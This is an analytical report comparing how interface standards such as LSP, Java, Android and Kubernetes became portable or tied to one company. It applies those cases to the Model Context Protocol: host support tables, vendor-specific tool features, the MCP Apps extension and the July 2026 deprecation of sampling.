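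Microsoft still hosts and edits the specification for the Language Server Protocol (LSP), and implementers don't have to pass a conformance suite. The leading client is Microsoft's free editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), for which it first developed the protocol. Even so, LSP has spread widely. Google maintains the server for its Go language, and the open-source LLVM project maintains one for C++. Editors with no connection to Microsoft, including Neovim and Emacs, have built-in clients. The protocol has also gained features that might otherwise have stayed with one editor. Version 3.16, released in December 2020, added a standard way for servers to colour code by its meaning, which VS Code already offered its extensions.

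Microsoft kept control of software and services around the protocol. The source code of VS Code is open, but the version most people download has a proprietary Microsoft licence. Other companies may build editors from the open code, as the AI coding editor Cursor did, but Microsoft's terms allow only Microsoft products to use its extension marketplace. Microsoft's extensions for working on a remote computer also have proprietary licences.

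Some of the language servers are also closed. In 2020 Microsoft released Pylance, a server for Python, to replace an earlier open-source one. Pylance uses an open-source engine, Pyright, but adds extra functions. Its licence limits it to Microsoft's own products, so a rival editor that supports every message in the protocol still has no right to run it. Microsoft enforced such terms lightly for years, but in April 2025 its extension for C and C++, whose licence already contained the restriction, stopped working in Cursor and other editors built from the VS Code source.

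Rivals filled the gaps themselves, without intervention from a court or regulator. The Eclipse Foundation runs an open marketplace called Open VSX, Cursor moved its users to open-source tools for C++, and volunteers have rebuilt many of Pylance's extra functions on top of Pyright. Rivals could adopt these substitutes quickly because the substitutes follow the same protocol as the parts they replace. LSP therefore reduced the damage, although it couldn't stop Microsoft from withdrawing its own server.

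### Kubernetes

Kubernetes manages containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A company specifies how many copies of each container it wants, and Kubernetes places them on available machines and replaces any that fail. Google developed it from its experience with a private system called Borg and released the code in June 2014. In July 2015 it handed the project to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which now also hosts MCP.

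Google was then well behind Amazon in renting out computing power, so it fits the pattern of a smaller company opening an interface to share in a larger network. Amazon had its own container service, but in 2018 it also began selling a managed version of Kubernetes, as Microsoft and Google already did.

The foundation had already started the Certified Kubernetes programme in November 2017. A company runs a public suite of tests on its product and posts the results, which the foundation checks. If the product passes, the company may use the certification mark and put the word "Kubernetes" in the product's name. The company has to repeat the tests at least once a year with a recent version. Customers can also run them. Anyone may still change the code and sell the result, but a seller whose product fails has to call it something else.

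The foundation limits these tests to stable, compulsory features that work with any provider. That keeps the tests fair, and it also leaves out much of what makes moving difficult. Suppose a shop runs its website on Amazon's Kubernetes service and wants to move to Google's. The description of its containers will mostly carry over, but several other things will not:

- The request for a load balancer, which spreads visitors across the copies of the site, has a standard form. The settings for encryption or internal traffic are often notes that only one provider's software understands.
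- The shop's storage settings name Amazon's types of disk.
- Permission for a container to read a private file store depends on each provider's own identity system.

The Kubernetes maintainers' Gateway API, which reached version 1.0 in October 2023, gives common names to many traffic settings that used to differ by cloud provider, and it has its own conformance tests. Databases and identity systems still differ by provider, and they may be the most expensive parts for a customer to replace.

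Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, has cited Kubernetes as proof that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control", as quoted in the Asimov's Addendum post. Merit surely helped, since rival systems were available. But Google also gave up the power to use the name or the tests to favour itself, and companies such as Amazon might not have sold a product whose rules a competitor could rewrite. No one can tell how Kubernetes would have done under Google's sole control.

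### Comparing the five

| Case | Control of the tests | Control of complementary products | Independent implementations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Sun | Microsoft, through Windows and Internet Explorer | Several, many based on Sun's licensed code | Microsoft's version split off, then stopped developing |
| Browser prefixes | Nobody could stop a browser from shipping | Apple, through the iPhone | Four main engines in 2012 | Rivals adopted the names, which are now compulsory |
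| Android | Google | Google, through the Play Store and Play Services | Some forks, few of them successful on phones outside China | Google kept its position; the EU fine stands |
| Language Server Protocol | No required tests | Microsoft, through its marketplace and closed servers | Many clients and servers | The protocol is portable; some leading servers are not |
| Kubernetes | A foundation | Each cloud provider, for its own services | Dozens of certified products, mostly from one shared code base | Core work moves easily; surrounding services do not |

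The number of independent implementations only partly explains whether an interface became tied to one company. Kubernetes has essentially one code base, yet it is among the most portable of the five, partly because no single seller owned that code. Browsers had four separate engines, but developers still wrote for one of them.

The effect of controlling compatibility tests also varies. Sun and Google both made compatibility a condition of getting something valuable, and both said they were preventing fragmentation. An American judge enforced Sun's condition against Microsoft, while the EU fined Google over its condition. Sun's condition applied to products that contained its own code, and Microsoft was much stronger than Sun wherever the two competed. Google's condition applied to every Android device a maker sold, including those without Google's apps, and Google already dominated search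 and Android app stores. The Kubernetes tests are used only to determine which products may use the Kubernetes name.

Control of complementary products fits the outcomes better. Google kept its position in Android even after it loosened its contracts, and Microsoft can still withdraw a language server from a competing editor. Whether a rival can supply the missing piece also matters. Opera could support "-webkit-transition" by treating it as another name for a feature it already had. Volunteers took far longer to rebuild Pylance's extra functions, and nobody outside Google has replaced Play Services for most Android apps outside China. Java's Windows functions were an extreme case, because they had nothing to call on a computer without Windows.

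These patterns are suggestive, but five cases aren't enough to establish what caused what. The cases are well known because somebody sued, complained or argued in public, or because they resemble MCP, so they leave out the many interfaces that caused no trouble. A fair test would need a list of standards drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. The factors also occur together. Google had the tests, the complementary products and a dominant market position at the same time, so we can't tell from Android which mattered most. Even three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations, more than five cases can cover, and any two of these cases also differ in decade, market and the companies involved.

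Explaining why Android ended up in Google's hands also requires knowing what would have happened if Google had acted differently, which nobody can observe. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could prove an abuse without always working this out, because it was enough in law that Google's conduct was liable to restrict competition. Google might have won most of its users on quality, and so might WebKit.

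## What does the Model Context Protocol leave each company to decide?

MCP specifies the messages that pass between a client and a server, but sets few binding rules for what the host then does with the model and the user.

The Model Context Protocol specification uses capitalized words to distinguish requirements from choices left to each company. Everyone who implements the protocol has to follow a rule marked MUST. They can depart from a recommendation marked SHOULD if they have a good reason, and anything marked MAY is optional.

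### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the invoicing company's server offers a tool named "search_invoices", and a user asks an assistant which bills a customer called Harper hasn't paid. The call goes through seven steps, and *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current Model Context Protocol specification, gives the rules for them.

1. The server lists its tools. The specification fixes this step. A server that offers tools must answer a request for the list. It may leave out tools that the user has no permission to use, but it can't otherwise give different connections different lists.
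2. The host chooses which tools to show the model. This is left to the host, with one small exception. A client that connects over the web must drop any tool with malformed instructions for copying its inputs into web headers.
3. The host converts those tools into its provider's request format. This is also left to the host, because MCP doesn't cover the API between a host and a model. The description of a tool's inputs goes under "inputSchema" in MCP, "input_schema" in Anthropic's API and "parameters" in OpenAI's.
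4. The model picks a tool. The designers of MCP meant models to choose for themselves, but a host may use any other arrangement, such as a button.
5. The host may ask the user for approval. This step is optional. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but doesn't require it.
6. The client sends the call and the server replies. The specification fixes the form of both messages and gives the server an option. If there are two customers called Harper, the server may reply that it needs more information, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Before the July 2026 revision, the server sent such questions as requests of its own, according to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026).
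7. The host decides how much of the reply the model sees. This is left to the host. Clients should pass on a tool's error messages so that the model can correct its request, but no rule covers the length of a successful reply.

The last step can change the answer the user gets. Suppose the search returns 2,000 invoices at 20 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English.) In May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted at most 25,000 tokens from a tool by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. It saved longer results to a file and gave the model a reference to the file. The server's author could raise the threshold for one tool, up to 500,000 characters, by adding a field named "anthropic/maxResultSizeChars", but the field has no effect in hosts that don't support it.

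### The same server in three hosts

Suppose the invoicing server offers the search tool, a resource containing the company's payment terms, a prompt template for a month-end summary, and the question about which Harper the user means. The table shows what happens to each in three well-known hosts. The entries for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, come from its *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* as of November 2026. Those for ChatGPT come from Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list kept by the community, as of May 2026.

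| Part of the server | VS Code with Copilot | Claude Code | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Works, subject to the session's approval policy | Works | Works |
| Payment terms (resource) | Doesn't automatically appear in the resource browser | User attaches it by typing "@" | Not listed |
| Month-end summary (prompt template) | Not available in Copilot sessions | User runs it as a "/" command | Not listed |
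| Which Harper? (request for user input) | Works while the agent is active; cancelled in Autopilot, a mode that runs without stopping | Opens a dialog in interactive sessions | Not listed |

Only the search tool works in all three hosts. ChatGPT may have gained more since May, because OpenAI was extending its MCP support by September.

The invoicing company can work around most of the gaps. Under the current specification, every request lists the optional features that the client supports, according to the Model Context Protocol release notes, so the server can see whether the host accepts requests for user input. If it doesn't, the search tool can return both Harpers as ordinary text, and the model can ask the user which one to check. A second tool can return the payment terms, an approach VS Code's documentation recommends when the agent needs the content. The month-end summary is harder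 to replace. VS Code's documentation suggests packaging such workflows as "skills", which are separate from MCP's prompt templates.

The portable version of this server therefore consists almost entirely of tools. The company can still offer the resource and the template to Claude Code users, but it would then have to maintain two versions of the same functions.

A company can also drop support for a feature. In June 2025, Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) of the VS Code team announced in *The Complete MCP Experience* that the editor supported the whole specification, including resources and prompts. By November 2026, the editor's documentation described its support as "not full MCP specification conformance". Microsoft had moved users to a new agent runtime that it shares with its other Copilot products. The older runtime, which does support prompt templates and resource browsing, is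 due to be removed in February 2027. A server author who relied on the 2025 announcement has to rebuild part of the work, even though neither the server nor the protocol's rules on prompts caused the problem.

### Support in other hosts

The next table covers six more hosts, using the May 2026 list and later additions from modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide that checked several companies' documentation on 26 October 2026.

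| Host | Company | Tools | Resources | Prompts | Requests for user input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Claude.ai | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Yes | By October | Yes | Not listed |
| Cursor | Cursor | Yes | By October | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Microsoft | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
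| goose | Block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Differences between products matter as much as differences between companies. OpenAI's Codex accepts resources and requests for user input, but the May list shows neither for ChatGPT. Claude Code accepts requests for user input, but the list doesn't show this for Claude.ai, which is also made by Anthropic. Anthropic designed the protocol, and its products support more of it than most do, but goose supports at least as much.

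A client may support a feature that an index doesn't list for it. The PyPI package *Index of all Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and their capabilities* doesn't list requests for user input among Claude Code's capabilities. But when modelcontextprotocol.info connected Claude Code to a test server in October 2026, the client declared support for them.

### What 1,723 applications do

Such tables cover the famous products, but Majeed and colleagues looked at the much larger number of applications whose code is public. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, 17 for phrases such as "MCP Host" in project descriptions and 29 for code that MCP applications typically contain. The searches found 21,355 projects, and 6,994 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

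Most of these projects weren't applications. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 68 and found only 21 applications. The rest were servers, libraries, documentation or unrelated code. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the whole set. Its labels matched theirs on 65 of the 68 projects they had read. It missed 2 of the 21 applications and didn't label anything else as an application. The final set had 1,723 applications.

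To find out how these applications used MCP, the researchers labelled 50 by hand and had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, label the rest from up to 20 files per question. When they checked 30 of the results, 96.5% of the labels were right.

The applications are most alike in areas that the specification doesn't cover. It has no rule about where an application keeps its list of servers, yet 85.2% of the applications keep it in a file. The file's name varies, and even the most common, mcp.json, is used by only 30.7% of those applications, while mcp_servers.json is used by 12.8%. So a program that copies a user's servers from one application to another, or checks them for security problems, can't rely on a single filename.

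The configuration files of two of the largest hosts have since become more alike. Claude Code reads a project's servers from a file named .mcp.json, which lists them under "mcpServers". VS Code's newer runtime reads a file with the same name, location and heading. A simple entry for a remote server should therefore work in both, although no rule requires it.

The applications differ most in how they control tool calls. In 37.2% of them, the user must approve a call before the tool runs. In 77.2%, users can switch servers or tools on and off in advance, after which the model can call anything that is on. A fifth of the applications have neither control. NextChat, for example, passes the model's request straight to the tool and records it, while ChatMCP shows a box that stays open until the user allows or refuses the call. Moving a server from ChatMCP to NextChat would remove a safeguard that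 the server's author may have counted on.

The 37.2% figure counts an approval step only where the code clearly shows one, so the model may have missed some in files it didn't see. About a tenth of the applications are gateways and similar components that may have no user to ask for approval. The sample also leaves out closed-code products such as ChatGPT and gives a project with 10 stars the same weight as one with 50,000, so the study measures developers' habits much better than it measures what most users experience.

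For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) spent 14 days that year collecting entries from six online directories of MCP software, and kept 341 working clients. Of these, 56.9% connected through Server-Sent Events (SSE), a way of streaming messages over the web, and 38.1% through stdio, which links programs on the same computer. Only 19.1% could connect to more than one server at a time. Users of the other 80.9% couldn't ask one assistant to search invoices on one server and then email a customer through another.

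By May 2026, Anthropic's documentation called SSE, the method chosen by more than half of the clients in the 2025 sample, "deprecated" and recommended a newer web connection. The two studies don't show a trend because Guo and colleagues sampled directories, while Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub and set a minimum number of stars.

### How a valid server can fail

Hosts set their own limits on schemas, names and the amount of text, so some of a server's tools can be unavailable in a particular host even when the server follows the specification.

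JSON Schema is the notation that describes a tool's inputs, such as "an invoice number, which must be text". MCP defaults to the 2020-12 edition unless the tool's author names another, and MCP's July 2026 revision lets authors use any keyword from that edition. If the search tool takes a pair of dates, a start and an end, its author describes the two positions with the 2020-12 keyword "prefixItems", which the older draft-07 edition lacks. A host that supports only draft-07 may ignore the keyword and stop checking the dates individually, or it may reject the tool.

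Among coding assistants, Glama's *MCP Client Compatibility Matrix*, one server author's notes, lists Augment as strict, rejecting JSON Schema 2020-12, and Cline and Continue as lenient. This is thin evidence about any one product, and the products may have changed since. Server authors can protect themselves by declaring the older draft-07 version, which MCP allows, and avoiding newer keywords.

Tool names cause a simpler problem. The specification recommends that a tool's name have at most 128 characters, and that a host combining several servers add something to tell apart two tools named "search". Claude Code puts the server's name in front. It also makes a tool unavailable if the full name exceeds 128 characters, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. For a server named "invoices", the added text "mcp__invoices__" takes 15 characters, which leaves 113 for the tool.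 A tool on that server with a 120-character name would follow the specification, but Claude Code would make it unavailable. Few authors choose names that long, but programs that generate tools from an existing API can.

The specification sets no limit on the number of tools. The practical limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. If 200 tools each have a 250-token description, the descriptions take up 50,000 tokens, or a quarter of a 200,000-token window, before the user has typed anything. To avoid this, Claude Code by default shows the model only the tools' names and lets it search for the full descriptions.

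In May 2026, this search was off by default when customers reached Claude through Google's cloud service or most intermediary services, so all the descriptions loaded at once. The same server and client could therefore leave much less room in the model's context window, depending on how the customer bought access. By November, Anthropic had limited the exception for Google's cloud to older models.

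Claude Code also shortens long tool descriptions. The limit was 2 KB in May 2026. According to claude.nagdy.me, a third-party copy of the documentation, it later rose to 4,096 characters for descriptions that load at the start and 16,384 for those that the model finds by searching. Claude Code would have cut an important warning at the end of a 3,000-character description under the old limit, but not under the new ones.

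Microsoft's documentation gives fewer numbers. It tells developers that a server's tools must pass the filters for each session, that Copilot products may refresh their lists of tools differently, and that only a real tool call confirms that a server works. Requirements can also differ in smaller ways. In a sample report from CanMCP, a tool that checks servers, a valid server passes the general checks and those for Claude but gets a warning for ChatGPT because some of its tools lack descriptions or labels that OpenAI recommends.

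Many of these examples come from Anthropic because it documents its limits in detail, so they don't show that Claude Code is stricter than its rivals. Neither study of MCP applications tested how often valid servers fail in practice, and no one has measured this for any provider.

### The case for leaving so much open

Small protocols with optional parts are normal, and they often last because they require little of the companies that adopt them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP's Open-World Vision* (September 2026) compares MCP to the web. A browser can open a site whose owner has never heard of it, and an AI application should likewise be able to connect to an unfamiliar server. The core rules cover what the application and server need to start communicating. Extensions cover needs that arise mostly inside one organisation, such as central control over staff accounts.

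Making every feature compulsory would also exclude useful products. An agent running overnight has nobody to fill in a form, which is a good reason for VS Code's Autopilot to cancel requests for form input. A voice assistant has no obvious place for "/" commands. If the specification required approval for every call, automated jobs would either break the rule or approve everything without human review.

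Hosts also need freedom to improve. If the first specification had required them to show the model every tool description in full, Anthropic couldn't have introduced tool search without violating it, and people who connect many servers would have less of the context window left for their own work. Companies now compete on choices like this one, and users benefit when a company finds a better method.

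These arguments justify letting hosts differ, but they don't justify how hard MCP makes it to see some of the differences. A client declares whether it can handle requests for user input, but it can't declare whether it shows users a server's resources or prompts. Server authors have to work this out from the requests that arrive or from documentation. Letting clients declare it would leave hosts just as free and spare server authors the guesswork.

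Support for MCP varies between host applications, so companies that run servers fall back on advising customers which host to use. Enginy's *Client Support Matrix*, a guide for customers of its MCP server, recommends Claude Code as the simplest starting point and warns that Codex, Cursor, VS Code and ChatGPT depend more on the exact version and setup. Uneven support can therefore steer customers towards one host, though one company's advice can't show how often that happens.

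Several volunteers and companies have tried to keep better records. The company Blues maintains a public table, *canimcp*, in which every entry other than "unknown" needs a source and a date. Blues built it because it considered the official list coarse and hard to maintain. A detailed official table has also been proposed, but the proposal still lacked the sponsor it needed for formal review when Blues described it.

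## How do one company's features get into, or around, a shared protocol?

The companies that sell AI models also help write MCP, and they keep releasing features that it lacks. MCP has taken some conventions from its originator's API. Some other features have stayed in one company's product, while others started there and later became shared extensions. The maintainers have also begun to withdraw a shared function, which sends developers back to individual providers for it.

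### Conventions from Anthropic's API

MCP resembles Anthropic's API most closely in sampling, which lets a server use the host's model. If the invoicing server needs a summary of a customer's letters, it can send the text to the host, whose model writes the summary. The request has to describe a conversation with a model, and every provider already had its own format for that.

The November 2025 version of MCP let models use tools during sampling. The table compares MCP's fields with those of the two companies' APIs, based on MCP's proposal for the change and the companies' documentation.

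| Item | MCP | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a tool's inputs | inputSchema | input_schema | parameters |
| Inputs in an ordinary tool call | arguments | input | arguments |
| Inputs in a tool call during sampling | input | input | arguments |
| Label linking a result to its call | toolUseId | tool_use_id | call_id |
| Roles in a conversation | user, assistant | user, assistant | system, user, assistant, tool |
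| Signal that the model has finished | endTurn | end_turn | stop |
| Effect of setting tool choice to "none" | No tool calls | Model may still call a tool | No tool calls |

MCP matches Anthropic in five of the seven rows and OpenAI in two. The match with OpenAI on "arguments" is only partial, because OpenAI sends them as a string of text that the developer's program has to decode, while MCP and Anthropic send structured data.

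Different names take little work to handle. A host that runs an OpenAI model converts them before passing anything to the model, and a developer has to write the conversion only once. Rules about behaviour can take more work because servers must follow them whichever model the host uses. For example, if a model asks for the weather in Paris and London at the same time, the sampling rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) require the server to return both results before the conversation can continue. The proposal's drafters noted that Claude's API requires this.

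The drafters didn't always follow Anthropic. They preferred OpenAI's meaning of "none". They also dropped a switch for turning off simultaneous tool calls, which both companies offered, because Google's Gemini API had no equivalent. Gemini also had no labels linking results to calls and relied on their order instead. The drafters suggested that a host could create the labels itself and use them to sort the results.

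The drafters also considered letting servers mark which parts of a prompt a provider should store for reuse, as Claude's API does. They noted that Anthropic could implement this easily but that it was unlikely to win approval if other companies found it hard, and they left it out.

Some of MCP's design choices favour no particular company. MCP describes tool inputs in JSON Schema, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs also use. Its messages use JSON-RPC, a general format for requests between programs, which the Language Server Protocol had already used.

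No one has measured whether the protocol's resemblance to Anthropic's API helps Claude. A large effect seems unlikely, because hosts convert the fields anyway and most of the fields that resemble Anthropic's belong to sampling, which the maintainers deprecated in July 2026.

### Features that Anthropic kept on its own platform

On 24 November 2025, fifteen days before it gave MCP to the foundation, Anthropic added several tool features to its developer platform rather than to the protocol. One was tool search, which keeps tool descriptions from filling the context window.

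A developer sends Claude's API every tool definition but marks most of them with "defer_loading". Claude's context window then starts with only a search tool of about 500 tokens and the few unmarked tools. When a task needs another tool, Claude searches the names and descriptions and loads the three to five definitions that fit. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example with more than 50 MCP tools, in which this reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

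Tool search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests with large tool libraries. Claude Opus 4 rose from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained less because it made fewer mistakes without tool search, so the accuracy benefit may shrink as models improve, though the token savings would remain.

Anthropic also introduced tool-use examples, which let a developer attach up to about five sample calls to a tool in a field named "input_examples". JSON Schema can require a due date to be text, but it can't show that a company writes dates as 2024-11-06 or that only critical support tickets need an escalation contact. Sample calls can show both. In Anthropic's tests, accuracy on complicated inputs rose from 72% to 90%. The company called the feature "a universal standard", although the field belonged to its own API and MCP had no equivalent.

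Programmatic tool calling, released the same day, lets Claude write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final answer. Claude could add up 2,000 invoices without reading each one. On complex research tasks, average token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297.

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models. The results show that the features help Claude, but they don't measure an advantage over other providers.

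OpenAI released its own tool search in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, according to Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026). In OpenAI's test on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, tool search cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. This result can't be compared with Anthropic's because the tasks and tool libraries differed. At the end of March, OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, still loaded MCP tool definitions at the start of a session. By November, OpenAI's Agents API deferred MCP tools automatically when the model supported it.

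OpenAI uses the same name, "defer_loading", but a developer who moves from Claude may still have to regroup their tools. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends grouping tools by MCP server or in named sets of fewer than ten, because its models were mostly trained to search such groups. A developer with 200 ungrouped tools would need at least 23 sets to follow that advice.

The two APIs also report a search differently, so OpenAI has matched what the feature does but not its format. Anthropic's API returns a block that looks like a tool call, but rejects the next request if the developer's program answers the block as one. OpenAI's returns the search and its results as two separate items. According to Laravel News, a shared library called Laravel AI converts the requests for both companies but not these replies.

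MCP itself has no tool search and no field for sample calls. Neither appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which covers everything added between November 2025 and July 2026. Under the revision, servers should list their tools in the same order every time and must state how long a host may reuse the list. Both changes make it easier for hosts to reuse text that a model has already processed, whichever provider they use.

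The lack of a shared tool search does little harm to the invoicing company. Its server works with Claude's tool search unchanged, and any other host can build its own. The lack of a field for examples matters more, because the server's author knows best how people should use the tool. The author can put a sample call in the tool's description, where any model can read it. JSON Schema also has an "examples" keyword, but MCP doesn't require hosts to show those examples to the model.

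### How ChatGPT's interfaces became a shared extension

If a tool returns 200 unpaid invoices as text, the user has to ask again for each new sort or filter. An interactive table inside the chat would be much easier to use. The programmers Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had built MCP-UI, an open project that let MCP servers supply such interfaces, and companies including Shopify and Postman had adopted it.

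In October 2025 OpenAI released the Apps SDK, which let developers put interfaces inside ChatGPT and reach more than 800 million users, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI called it an open standard built on MCP. According to Asimov's Addendum, a newsletter linked to the Social Science Research Council, the server side was compatible with MCP, but the SDK also required new functions in the host that OpenAI documented poorly and didn't intend other platforms to implement.

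MCP's maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic then joined MCP-UI's creators to write a common version. They published the proposal on 21 November 2025, warning that different conventions could split the ecosystem (Model Context Protocol, 2025). MCP Apps became the protocol's first official extension on 26 January 2026. The maintainers promised that a developer could reach several popular hosts "without writing a single line of client-specific code" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

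With MCP Apps, the invoicing server stores its table as a web page and attaches the page's address to the search tool. The host fetches the page and shows it in a sealed frame inside the chat. When the user clicks "send reminder", the page sends a request to the host, which can ask for the user's consent before calling the reminder tool. Hosts that don't support the extension ignore the page, so the proposal recommends that the search tool also return a useful text answer.

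Claude, goose and a preview version of VS Code supported MCP Apps on the day it was announced, and ChatGPT added support that week. In April, Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) also listed Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Postman as supporting it. OpenAI adopted the extension's shared names, but its own older names still work in ChatGPT for existing apps.

ChatGPT still had functions of its own in November 2026. The table combines OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* with OpenAI's *Reference*.

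| What the interface does | ChatGPT's own name | Shared alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Links a tool to its page | openai/outputTemplate | _meta.ui.resourceUri |
| Calls a tool | window.openai.callTool | tools/call |
| Sends a follow-up message | window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage | ui/message |
| Takes payment inside ChatGPT | window.openai.requestCheckout | None; OpenAI recommends linking to the seller's own checkout |
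| Opens the user's ChatGPT file library | window.openai.selectFiles | None |
| Opens a window controlled by ChatGPT | window.openai.requestModal | None |
| Saves what the user selected | window.openai.setWidgetState | None; the server can store it |
| Approves outside sites that get a link back to the chat | redirect_domains | None |

The list also includes small conveniences, such as the status message users see while a tool runs. Payment inside ChatGPT could be the most valuable item, but it was still in a private test with selected marketplaces.

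OpenAI advises developers to check whether a function exists before calling it, rather than whether the host is ChatGPT. Another host could therefore supply some of the functions under the same names, as Opera did with "-webkit-" styles. A rival could provide a pop-up window that way, but not access to a user's ChatGPT files or saved payment methods, because OpenAI holds the accounts.

OpenAI's changelog shows that the company kept adding features after the joint standard. In March 2026, it introduced the file library function and let interfaces upload files other than images. The draft MCP extension for files arrived eight months later, and the maintainers expect a stable version by the end of 2026.

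That draft won't make existing ChatGPT file tools portable without some rework. Suppose the invoicing company offers a tool that reads a supplier's bill from a PDF. For ChatGPT, the tool's file input must require a download link and a file number, and OpenAI rejects the tool if that input requires anything else. The sample input in the Model Context Protocol draft requires an identifier, a file type and a size. One input can't satisfy both, so the company would need two versions until OpenAI supports the extension. ChatGPT also gives the server a link to fetch the file from, whereas a client following the draft would upload a large file itself.

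Many apps from late 2025 may still use only ChatGPT's older names, which other hosts don't have to recognise. Nobody has published a count, so how much lock-in this causes is unknown.

### Whether control is moving from the protocol to the products

The essay in Asimov's Addendum, written after Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation, uses tool search and the Apps SDK to argue that a model company can influence the standard without controlling its text. Even if a foundation keeps the rules neutral, the company can add features to its own host until MCP works noticeably better there, and developers would then build for that host. The essay compares this to Google's position in Android.

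The essay also argues that companies could bundle the model, the agent loop and their own tools on their own servers, so that developers would have to rebuild much of an application to change models. It concludes that protecting MCP requires protecting the independence of the developers who use it, which may be harder than protecting the specification.

The essay says that Anthropic probably didn't intend to favour its own client, since it donated the protocol days later and the features were still in testing. It concedes that companies had a good record of sharing such innovations until then, but warns that continued sharing "is not guaranteed".

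Events over the following year mostly supported the concession. OpenAI copied tool search within about four months, and interactive interfaces went from ChatGPT to an official MCP extension in less than four months. If tool search had been worth 1 cent a call to the customer with 2 million calls a year, a four-month lead would have been worth about $6,700. The file functions took longer, and MCP still has no field for sample calls.

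These cases differ in who has to do the work. Tool search operates entirely within the host, so a rival can copy it without anyone's agreement, and every MCP server benefits. Interfaces, files and sample calls need work from the server's author, who must repeat it or choose one host if each host requires a different format. The essay's warning therefore applies much more to these features, and for them a shared format matters more than having rivals copy the feature.

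The protocol's release schedule lets companies add features to their own products before the protocol supports them. Under the release cycle that the maintainers announced in November 2026, planning begins eight months before each version, and proposals have to be final two and a half months before it. A feature that misses the deadline waits for a later version. Extensions can move faster. MCP Apps, for example, became official 66 days after it was proposed. A company may still find it easier to release a feature first and discuss a standard afterwards, which also gets the feature to users sooner.

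### The July 2026 revision and the end of sampling

In their release-candidate announcement, the maintainers called the 2026-07-28 version the protocol's largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its main change made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client and a web-based server began with an introductory exchange, and the server could keep a record of the session. If the invoicing company ran ten copies of its server, it had to send each user back to the same copy or give all ten access to the same session records.

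Each request is now self-contained, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished invoice, can return a reference number, which the model passes back with its next call. Each web request also names the tool in its header, so a company's gateway can direct or limit traffic without reading the message itself.

These changes help anyone who runs a server on ordinary web hosting. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release announcement, staff at Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, which all sell hosting, welcomed the new version. Developers whose servers relied on session records have to rewrite that part. The revision also gave extensions a formal place in the protocol. One extension, Tasks, was contributed by Amazon and covers long-running jobs. Features can now enter MCP through companies other than its originator.

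The same revision deprecated sampling and two lesser functions. *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Kurtis Van Gent, a core maintainer, filed the proposal, SEP-2577, on 15 April 2026. Only five months earlier, the maintainers had expanded sampling by adding tools to it.

Sampling was unusually neutral between providers. The host chose the model, and the server never needed an account or API key from any model company. The server could state a preference, as in an example from the Model Context Protocol specification where it requests a Claude Sonnet model and rates the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1. A host without access to Claude could substitute a similar Gemini model.

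In SEP-2577, published by Model Context Protocol, the maintainers gave four main reasons for dropping it:

- Few clients supported it, although it had been in the protocol since November 2024.
- It was hard to implement properly. A host had to ask the user for approval, choose a model and, since the November 2025 expansion, handle repeated tool calls.
- It created security risks. A malicious server could send the user's model hidden instructions or use it to extract private data.
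- Servers had an alternative, because they could call a model provider's API directly and choose the model themselves.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a documentation page for users of the TypeScript SDK, now recommends that alternative. It tells developers to import their provider's library and use their own key, and notes that only one line of the tool's code has to change. But if the invoicing server writes 10,000 summaries a month at 1 cent each, its owner now pays $100 a month that users used to cover through their own assistants. The customers' letters also go to a model company that the user may not have chosen.

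Most of the evidence suggests that removing sampling was sensible. Many hosts lacked it, so a server's author could never count on it and needed another method anyway. Removing it makes new hosts easier to build and closes a route for attacks. Many servers can instead return the letters as an ordinary tool result and let the host's model summarise them, though this works less well for a server that needs a model several times in the middle of a job.

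The argument from low use is partly circular, though, because hosts decide which functions to support, and the companies behind some of the largest hosts also sell the API access that replaces sampling. Nothing suggests that these sales motivated the maintainers. SEP-2577 refers to a table of client support but doesn't name the hosts that lacked sampling, so it doesn't show whether Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini ever offered it. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that VS Code supported the whole specification, which included sampling.

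Unlike tool search, the removal of sampling favours no particular provider, because any model company can sell the replacement. But each server that used sampling now needs its own provider, so its author faces switching costs. The author can reduce this dependence by using a widely copied API format or running an open model. No one has published a count of the servers that used sampling, so the size of the loss is unmeasured.

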